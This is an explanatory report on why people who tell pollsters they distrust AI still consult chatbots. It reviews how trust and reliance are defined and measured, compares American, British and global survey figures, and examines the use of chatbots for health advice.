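# The gap between stated distrust of AI and actual reliance on its advice

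## What do trust and reliance mean, and how are they measured?

In opinion surveys, many people say that they distrust artificial intelligence (AI). Many people also ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice about health, money, law and relationships. A person can easily do both. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that she does not trust AI, then receive a blood test result that evening with one value in red. Her doctor's office is closed, so she asks a chatbot what the value means.

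Someone who tells a pollster she distrusts AI and then asks an AI program a question that evening has not necessarily contradicted herself. The pollster asked about the technology as a whole, while she consulted one program about one question. Asking the question also doesn't show that she believed the answer or acted on it. The apparent size of the gap between distrust and reliance therefore depends on which attitudes researchers ask about and which actions they count.

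### Attitude and behaviour

The usual vocabulary comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. You trust an adviser, human or machine, if you expect it to serve you well when its failure could harm you. You rely on it if you act on its advice or let that advice change your decision.

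Researchers draw the line between trust and reliance in different places. Lee and See quote a widely used 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention, and they note that some writers treat trust as the risky act itself. If trusting a chatbot simply meant acting on its advice, nobody could rely on a chatbot they distrusted, and by definition the gap would not exist.

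Lee and See avoid this with a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any step can fail to lead to the next, so trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. The woman with the blood test may believe that chatbots invent things, distrust them for that reason, and intend to wait for her doctor, but ask anyway because she is worried and it is nine in the evening.

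Consulting an AI means asking it for advice, whether or not one acts on the answer. Deference is a strong form of reliance, in which a person replaces their own or another adviser's judgement with the AI's. A patient who brings her next appointment forward because of a chatbot's explanation has relied on it. If she drops her doctor's treatment plan because the chatbot's answer contradicted it, she has deferred to the chatbot.

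Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong and one would have done better without it. Researchers often don't check whether the person would have done better without the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should and reject it when they should not. In ten of them, researchers counted every wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance. If a patient already thinks a worrying test result is harmless and a chatbot wrongly agrees, she would count as overrelying, although the chatbot didn't change her mind. In another ten, researchers looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start, and counted overreliance as giving up a right answer for a wrong one. This narrower count separates the AI's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway,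 but it misses the patient who would have phoned her doctor if the chatbot had not reassured her.

### What a person trusts or distrusts

A question about trust has to specify what is being trusted, which may be AI in general, the companies that build it, one product, or a single answer that the product has just given. The woman with the blood test could answer differently in each case without contradicting herself. She might distrust AI in general because she expects it to destroy jobs, and distrust the companies with her medical data, but find her own chatbot fairly dependable and see no reason to doubt what it tells her about a blood value.

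Lee and See describe a similar range in trust between people, from trust in institutions to trust in a particular person, and report that general and specific trust do not seem to be reliably related. For example, employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems fair and supportive. This evidence is old and concerns human relationships, so it cannot establish how opinions of AI relate to opinions of a chatbot, but it is a good reason not to treat a survey figure about "AI" as a figure about chatbot answers.

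People can also base their trust on different grounds. Lee and See list a machine's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A respondent who distrusts AI companies is probably thinking about purpose, while someone deciding whether to believe an AI's explanation of a blood test result has more reason to think about performance. People can also trust a machine with one function but not others. For example, someone might trust a chatbot to explain a medical term but never let it choose a dose.

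### From asking to delegating

Behaviour also comes in steps. A person may ask a chatbot for advice, believe the answer, act on it, and finally let the system act for them, for instance by sending an email in their name. People can take one step without taking the next. For example, they can consult a chatbot only to prepare questions for a doctor, or to see whether it agrees with what they have already decided.

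Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured how people's willingness to use an AI falls as it does more on their behalf. They showed 121 people in the United States and Britain the replies of three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The participants then considered new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act for them. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers had built the advisers around each participant's own values, so the exact percentages will not carry over to ordinary chatbots. Still, a survey that doesn't distinguish between kinds of use will group people who would let an AI send an email with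 people who would only ask it what to write.

### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure trust is a rating scale, on which respondents rate how much they agree with statements about an adviser, often from 1 to 7. Scales are cheap and reach many people at once. They also measure the attitude itself, which nobody can observe from outside. However, they don't record what respondents do, and Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

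People can rely on advice from a source they say they distrust, or say they trust a source without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Roughly 150 people discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, a similar number discussed it with another participant, and a third group had no adviser. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference by the conventions of psychology. Yet average donations were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could easily produce differences of this size.

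When advisers named a sum, the chatbot and the humans recommended almost the same amount, about £36 on average. Participants who followed either closely would have donated similar amounts, so the donations are a poor test of whose advice they followed and don't show that trust made no difference to reliance. By contrast, participants in an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

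Some researchers ask about intentions instead, for example whether a respondent would use the same adviser again. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants whose adviser worked with an AI assistant rated their trust in the adviser, in the assistant and in the two as a team. They also said how likely they were to return to the adviser, which the researchers analysed separately as a proxy for behaviour rather than a measure of trust. An intention is closer to behaviour than an attitude is, but it is still a prediction. Someone who says she would never ask a chatbot about her health may do so when she gets a worrying test result.

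Surveys can also ask what people have already done, but people may misremember. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' reports of their use with the app's logs. About 60% gave a figure for time spent that matched the log to within 25%, and nearly all the others gave one that was too high. For how often they used the app, 74% matched, and about two thirds of the rest gave too low a figure. The direction of the error can therefore depend on the question. Errors about chatbot use may be larger or smaller than these. When a survey asks whether people acted on a chatbot's advice, there is usually no log to check the answer against.

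### Company logs

Companies that run chatbots have records of what users typed, so they don't have to rely on users' memories, but they still have to define what counts as seeking advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. About 6% qualified, and 27% of those were about health and wellness. The classifier excluded requests for objective information, so a woman who asks what a high blood test result means might not count as seeking guidance, although she would if she asked whether to go to hospital.

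United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 49% of ChatGPT messages fall under "asking", a category that includes both advice and information. The two companies have different users, but most of the gap between 6% and 49% probably comes from the different definitions, and from counting conversations in one case and messages in the other.

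Logs also don't record what happened after the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or how they acted on the guidance. Users do express some of their doubts in the conversation itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or opted to contribute. They used a language model to label each reply. In 28.7% of the replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked the AI to support its answer or disputed it.

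The remaining 71.3% are labeled "accepting", which means that the user continued without any visible check, not that they relied on the claim. Some may have looked it up elsewhere, or disbelieved it and changed the subject. The count also excludes users who never replied, such as someone who closed the window and phoned a doctor, because a pair requires a reply.

Usage logs are also hard for researchers to get, because the companies decide who sees them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations through a tool that protects users' privacy. Anthropic believed these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

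Researchers can ask users for their chat records instead of relying on the companies to share them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, donated them to the researchers and then filled in a survey. This links each person's survey answers to what they typed, which neither a poll nor a company log can do alone. The design is weaker for studying distrust because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone whose distrust had kept them to a few questions.

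### The judge-advisor experiment

Even a complete chat history leaves open what the person would have decided without the AI. The judge-advisor experiment deals with this by having people answer twice. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate of some quantity, then sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a final one, often with a payment for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

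weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the adviser says 160, and the participant settles on 130. She has moved 30 out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means she deferred completely and adopted the adviser's estimate.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the method to test whether people give the same advice more or less weight when it is attributed to an algorithm. The 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. The mean weight of advice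 was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Since the advice was identical, the difference must come from what people assumed about its source. Both figures are below 0.5, which is generally the best weight to give advice from a single randomly chosen peer. In earlier research, people typically moved only 30 to 35% of the way towards human advice.

If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the formula cannot measure reliance in a participant who agreed with the adviser from the start. A first estimate close to the advice can produce extreme values. Someone who starts at 158, hears 160 and ends at 165 has a weight of 3.5. Logg and colleagues followed the common practice of setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. A high weight does not indicate good judgement, because a person who moves all the way to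 a badly wrong number also scores 1.

For decisions with no scale, such as whether to approve a loan, researchers count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch after seeing its advice. Agreement is the weaker measure because a person who thinks like the AI will agree with it without being influenced. Neither count measures whether the person was right to agree or switch.

These findings may not carry over to daily life. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI. They also point out that studies mostly measure one-off encounters, and that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, often gives answers that can't be scored against a fixed right answer. Participants in judge-advisor experiments normally receive advice whether or not they want it, so these experiments don't show whether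 distrust might have kept them from asking.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving less weight to advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is as good as a human's or better. The term goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which describes five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

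Algorithm appreciation is the reverse, giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine. Logg and colleagues named it after results like the one with the photograph. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts from the model or the human chose the model more often than the human. Later writers have still cited those studies as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

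## What do people say about AI, and how many use it?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and more than twice as many expect AI to be bad for society as expect it to be good. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes, and 24% used one daily. Asked about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years", 16% expected it to be positive, 40% negative, and 31% equally positive and negative.

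Other American pollsters found much the same combination in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Of these, 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. The most common answer, from 49%, was that they could trust it "only some of the time". Someone with that view can sensibly use AI for research and check the parts that matter, though a computer scientist at the university called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

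In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

The most recent large survey covered 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, with nobody checking, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure, and around half opposed any use of AI in those decisions. More people would accept AI as an assistant (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). People usually can't ignore an institution's decision about them the way they can ignore a chatbot's advice, so someone could use AI every day and still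 object to it deciding who gets parole.

### How many people use AI?

The Rutgers figure of 72% is much higher than Pew's 49%, partly because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up has "used" an AI tool, but doesn't "ever use" a chatbot now. The samples also differ, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, while Rutgers used a nonprobability sample, taking people from online survey panels until it had the right numbers by age, gender, race and region, and then weighting the answers to match the population. People who answer online surveys probably use more technology than other people their age, and weighting may not fully correct for that.

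Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to about half 18 months later, but Pew changed both whom it asked and how it worded the question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted the remaining 28% as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone. The 2024 figure may therefore have missed some users who didn't know the word "chatbot" but would have recognised the name ChatGPT in the question. Pew also changed the wording from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", which should have lowered the figure, because people who had tried a chatbot once and stopped could now say no.

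The change in who answered cannot explain the whole rise. Only 13% of adults in 2026 had heard nothing about chatbots. Even if all of them had said they use one, which is unlikely, the users who had heard of chatbots would still make up 36% of adults, more than the 33% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues also report answers to a question about how often people think they interact with AI, which was worded the same way both times. The share answering "several times a day" or "almost constantly" rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026. Use has clearly grown, but the 16-point difference between 33% and 49% is not an exact measure of the growth.

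Figures can also mislead when people repeat them without saying what they measure. A press release by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, put daily use of AI chatbots at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. That is less than half of Pew's 24%. The questionnaire in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults from 29 July to 10 August, explains the difference. The pollsters asked how often people get information about the government from a chatbot, so someone who uses ChatGPT every day only for recipes would not count as a daily user.

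ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) makes a different error with the Pew survey, reporting that 42% of adults who use chatbots search for information with them. That figure is the share of all adults, and the share of chatbot users is 86%. The same correction raises the figure for medical advice from 20% of all adults to 42% of chatbot users.

### What do people distrust?

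Measured distrust varies even more than measured use. The table lists the share of American adults who gave a negative answer to each of nine questions between February and August 2026.

| Object of the question | Negative answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | 76% | Quinnipiac University |
| Accuracy of answers | Not very or not at all confident that AI's information is reliable | 49% | AP-NORC |
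| Data security | AI will make my personal information less secure | 71% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Companies | Trust AI companies a little or not at all to do what is best for users | 69% | CNN poll, reported by ABC News |
| Companies | Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Society | AI will do more to hurt than to help over 10 years | 52% | AP-NORC |
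| Society | AI's effect over 20 years will be negative | 40% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The respondent | AI's effect on me over 20 years will be negative | 31% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The respondent | AI will do more to hurt than to help me over 10 years | 26% | AP-NORC |

Estimates of the share of Americans who distrust AI range from about a quarter to three quarters, partly because the survey questions cover different subjects. People are much more pessimistic about companies and data than about their own future with AI. They also expect more harm to others than to themselves. In the AP-NORC survey, twice as many people thought AI would hurt society as thought it would hurt them personally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

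People decide whether to use a chatbot largely on what it does for them, which helps explain the gap between distrust and use. In the Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots make them more informed, and 10% said that chatbots make them less informed. A person can find chatbots informative and still expect AI to be bad for the country.

Much of the remaining spread probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and Pew had a similar option. About 40% took the negative side in both polls. AP-NORC had no balanced option, though people could say that AI would not make much difference or that they were not sure, and 52% chose harm. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm in their day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm. Many people with mixed feelings will choose harm if they have to pick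 a side. The questions also differ in other ways, such as how many years ahead they look, so the balanced option may not account for the whole difference.

The two polls on accuracy also group their answers differently. The 76% in the table includes everyone who would trust AI "only some of the time". AP-NORC's nearest equivalent is "somewhat confident", which 41% chose, but it reported that answer separately from the negative ones. The results are much closer if only the most negative answer counts. In the first poll, 27% said they can hardly ever trust AI's information, and in AP-NORC's, 19% were not at all confident in it. Only a minority therefore firmly distrust AI's answers, and only 9% in the AP-NORC survey were extremely or very confident in them.

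Answers about companies and government also depend on who is in power. In late 2024, Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican in the White House, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The overall figure stayed at about 46%, so it does not show the shift within each party. Nothing about chatbots explains this reversal. Some people asked about trust in AI are presumably giving their opinion of the government or of the businessmen around it.

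### Did use keep rising as opinion worsened?

Both AI use and negative views of AI rose on every measure that covers the past year. In Quinnipiac's trend sheet (Quinnipiac University, 2026), the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The interviewers read out a different list of activities in 2026, which may have affected the answers about use. Some of the rise in pessimism came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good fell by only four points. In the Rutgers surveys, use of a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026, and the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

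In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Over roughly the same years, Pew's figures for ChatGPT use rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though the last figure comes from the changed question. Use grew both when opinion improved and when it worsened, so national opinion of AI's effects seems to have had little to do with how many people started using it.

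Fewer Americans now doubt AI's information, but more expect AI to hurt society. In the AP-NORC surveys, the share who were not confident that AI's information is reliable fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. But the share who expected AI to hurt society rose from 44% in September 2025 to 52% in August 2026, while the share who expected it to hurt them personally stayed at 26%. Gallup found that the share of people who think AI is worse than humans at giving advice has fallen since 2023, by five points for medical advice and six for financial advice. In the Pew surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in companies in both 2024 and 2026.

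Quinnipiac found little change in trust in AI's information. In 2025, 22% of respondents said they could trust it most or almost all of the time, and 21% said so in 2026, a difference well within the poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. The Decoder nevertheless reported the poll under the headline *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. People's opinion of AI's effects on their lives, on education and on jobs did fall. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that Americans are increasingly turning to AI for information while trusting that information less.

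These parallel trends cannot show that opinion has no effect on use, because use might have grown faster if opinion had not worsened. Not all of the growth comes from free choice. Among employed adults in the Rutgers survey, 31% said their job requires them to use AI, and 60% of adults in the Pew survey read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Each poll also surveyed a different set of people, so we can't tell from the trends whether the new users and the new pessimists are the same people.

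### Are the users and the distrustful the same people?

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI for research and 76% said they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. These figures add up to 127%, so at least about a quarter of adults must belong to both groups. In the Pew survey, 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Those two groups might not overlap, because the figures total less than 100%.

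NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that people who use AI more often are more likely to trust it. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 US adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had some or a lot of trust. That share was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among those who never used it.

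Combining these figures with the size of each group suggests that about 21% of all adults used AI despite having little or no trust in its information. Daily users were 21% of adults, weekly users 16% and occasional users 26%, and the shares of these groups with little or no trust were 20%, 26% and 47%. Since roughly half of all adults had little or no trust, about two in five of the distrustful used AI in their personal lives anyway. More than half of these distrustful users used AI only occasionally, and NORC did not ask whether they acted on what they read. The group is much smaller than headlines about the contradiction between use and trust would suggest, because most users had at least some trust in AI's information.

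Opinions about society follow the same pattern in the NORC data. Two thirds of daily users thought AI would make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Age groups seem to show the opposite. In the Pew survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to be negative (48%), while 23% of those aged 65 and over used chatbots and 35% were negative. Both patterns can hold if young people are more negative overall but young users are less negative than young non-users. Jobs are one reason for young people to worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to cut the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

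Frequent users can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of adults overall.

People also get a lot of information from non-AI sources they don't trust much, and they did so before chatbots existed. AP-NORC asked people how much they used and trusted 15 sources of information about the government. Social media was the most used, with 42% getting such information there at least daily, but only 12% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit. For AI chatbots, the figures were 11% and 7%.

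### Britain and other countries

Trust appears much higher in British figures. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots on particular topics, using a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". At least 63% trusted chatbots "somewhat" or "very much" on each of elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Trust in other sources was often higher. On health, 67% had at least some trust in chatbots, compared with 97% for experts and 82% for online search.

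The researchers recruited these people through Prolific, a website that pays participants to complete studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts warn that this is well above other British estimates and cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, in which 58% had used one. Users trust AI more than non-users do, so a sample made up mostly of users will look trusting in any country. By a rough calculation from the NORC figures, about 65% of the American respondents would have had some or a lot of trust, instead of 50%, if 93% of them had been users, with the same mix of daily, weekly and occasional use. That 65% is within the British range for the five topics.

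The check doesn't prove that the British and the Americans think alike, because the questions differ and having once tried a chatbot is not the same as using one now. The two countries still look far apart on one subject, government and its services. In Britain 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, while 71% of Americans in the AP-NORC survey trusted them only a little or not at all for information about the government. But those Americans had little trust in any source on this subject, and the scales differed.

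The British survey also found that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. A single figure for "attitudes to AI" can convey little, because a poll that measured only enthusiasm or only worry would have missed this overlap.

Wide use and limited trust also occur together outside rich English-speaking countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% intentionally used AI regularly for personal, work or study purposes. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that more than half were unwilling to trust it. These groups must overlap,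 so at least about one person in six used AI regularly but was unwilling to trust it, and the true share may be much larger. In Australia, Gillespie and colleagues found that half of the population used AI regularly and 65% expected benefits from it, although trust was low. These answers are about two years old, and they concern trust in AI systems in general, not in a chatbot's answers.

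## Do people use chatbot health advice that they say they distrust?

About one in ten American adults consult AI about health but distrust its answers. Probably far fewer act on advice they distrust, although the main surveys don't report that number directly. Health is the best subject for comparing trust in AI with use of it because several surveys measured both in the same people.

### How many people ask AI about their health?

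About a third of American adults use chatbots for health information or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and a fifth used them to understand lab results.

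Use of AI for health information is rising quickly. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used it this way at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In October 2025, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) put the share who had ever done so at 27%. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases since then were among people aged 45 and over and first-time users.

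Most people still get health information from sources other than chatbots. In KFF's March report, 80% of adults had asked a health professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine. Only 8% of Americans turn to AI first, according to YouGov. Some search engine users presumably also read an AI summary above the results, without thinking of themselves as AI users.

Company records confirm that health questions are common. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, and more than 40 million people send one every day. In Anthropic's newer logs, requests for guidance on health and wellness made up only about 1.6% of conversations with Claude, but Anthropic used a much narrower definition than OpenAI, which counted even questions about insurance claims.

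A count of messages cannot show who asked or what they did next. A question about chemotherapy may come from a patient, a patient's daughter or a nursing student. The count also cannot show how many of these people distrusted the answer, so the surveys are needed for that.

### How many of the users distrust the answers?

The most detailed figures come from a survey that Gallup ran with West Health, a group of non-profit organisations, between 27 October and 22 December 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that, among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 33% trusted the accuracy of its health information, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly.

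KFF reported a much higher level of trust. Among adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. The polls differ mainly because Gallup offered a neutral answer. If everyone who chose it had instead said "a fair amount", Gallup's trusting share would have been 66%. On that basis, about a third of users in each poll distrust AI's health information (34% in Gallup's and about 31% in KFF's).

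It is hard to work out what share of all adults this represents. The 34% is a share of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Gallup found that 25% of adults had used AI for health information or advice, but its other figures imply that the 30-day group is much larger than that, so 34% of 25%, or 8.5%, is not a reliable estimate.

One sign that people act on AI health advice is Gallup's estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of it. The estimate is based on the 14% of recent users who said they had done so. However, West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) equates a quarter of adults with just over 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults.

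The figures for particular topics imply a similar number. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days, and 23% about physical symptoms. Among recent users, Raynes and Maese report shares of 59% and 58%. Recent users are therefore about 41% of adults by the nutrition and exercise figures (24/59) and 40% by the symptom figures (23/58). West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 respondents for the question about skipped visits, or 43% of the 5,660 people in the survey.

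Based on the roughly 40% of adults who were recent users, about 14% of adults used AI for health and distrusted it, not 8.5%. Gallup does not explain why more people reported using AI for health in the past month than reported ever using it. The general question probably made people think of medical care, while the later questions named subjects such as nutrition. An Associated Press report published by PBS (2026) applied the 25% to the past 30 days, which doesn't fit the other figures.

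Gallup also defined AI broadly. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% of recent users had used a conversational tool such as ChatGPT, 55% an AI feature in a web search, and 17% a wearable device with AI insights. Some of the 14% may therefore have only read a summary above their search results.

The table lists this estimate with three others from KFF's polls. Each is the share of adults who did something, multiplied by the share of them who expressed a doubt about it.

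| What people did | What they doubted | Share of all adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for health in the past 30 days | Accuracy of AI's health information | About 14% | Raynes and Maese |
| Asked AI about physical health in the past year | Reliability of AI's health information | About 9% | KFF, March |
| Used AI for health at least monthly | Their own ability to tell true from false health information from AI | About 9% | KFF, June |
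| Uploaded medical information to an AI tool | Privacy of medical information given to AI | About 8% | KFF, March |

The shares cannot be added together because the same person may appear in several rows. They are also approximate because the published percentages are rounded and the KFF rows on reliability and on telling true from false may include a few people who didn't answer.

Most people who distrust AI's health information don't use it. KFF found that only 18% of adults who had not asked AI about their physical health trusted it on health. Together with the figures for users, this suggests that about two thirds of all adults don't trust AI on health, and that about 13% of that group had asked it about their physical health in the past year, compared with about 61% of those who do trust it. Part of this difference may be because people come to trust AI after using it.

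The same pattern holds for general feelings about AI. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about its growing use ask chatbots about health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited than concerned.

It is hard to tell whether users have become more trusting. KFF's *Most Who Use Artificial Intelligence Doubt AI Chatbots Provide Accurate Health Information* (2024) reported that 56% of AI users were not confident that chatbots give accurate health information. In 2026, 31% of people who used AI for physical health lacked trust, but the 2024 figure covers all AI users, including people who had never asked a chatbot about health.

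People can also find an answer useful without considering it accurate. For example, a chatbot can suggest what to ask a doctor even if some of its explanation is wrong. In the June Pew survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. If about a third of them distrust it, as in the Gallup survey, most of those who do must still find it at least somewhat helpful. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that in an earlier Pew survey nearly half rated chatbots very convenient for health information, but only 18% rated them extremely or very accurate.

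### Asking, supplementing a doctor and replacing one

Much of this use accompanies medical care. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users turned to AI because they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they like to do it afterwards. Almost half said AI had made them more confident talking to a provider. A patient who distrusts a chatbot takes little risk by using it this way, because a doctor can correct its mistakes.

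KFF asked whether people had followed up with a professional after consulting AI. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% had seen or contacted a doctor or other provider, and 42% had not. For mental health, 42% had followed up and 58% had not. About 12% of all adults had asked AI about physical health and not followed up, and about 9% had done the same for mental health. Young people were the most likely to have done this. For physical health, the share was about 21% among adults under 30, roughly twice that among older adults.

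People who don't follow up with a doctor after asking a chatbot have not necessarily used it in place of one. Someone who asks how to treat a blister, for example, would probably not have made an appointment anyway. The Associated Press described a 42-year-old Texan, Tiffany Davis, who consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor when she has questions about symptoms from her weight-loss injections. ChatGPT has replaced a conversation with her doctor only if she would otherwise have called rather than waited for the symptom to pass.

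Gallup asked whether information or advice from AI had led people not to go to "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen". Among recent users, 14% said yes, which is about 5 or 6% of all adults. The question measures reliance because it concerns a decision that AI changed, although respondents had to judge what they would have done without it.

West Health also says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. That figure is probably the share who answered no to the same question, which would include people who had no reason to see a provider that month.

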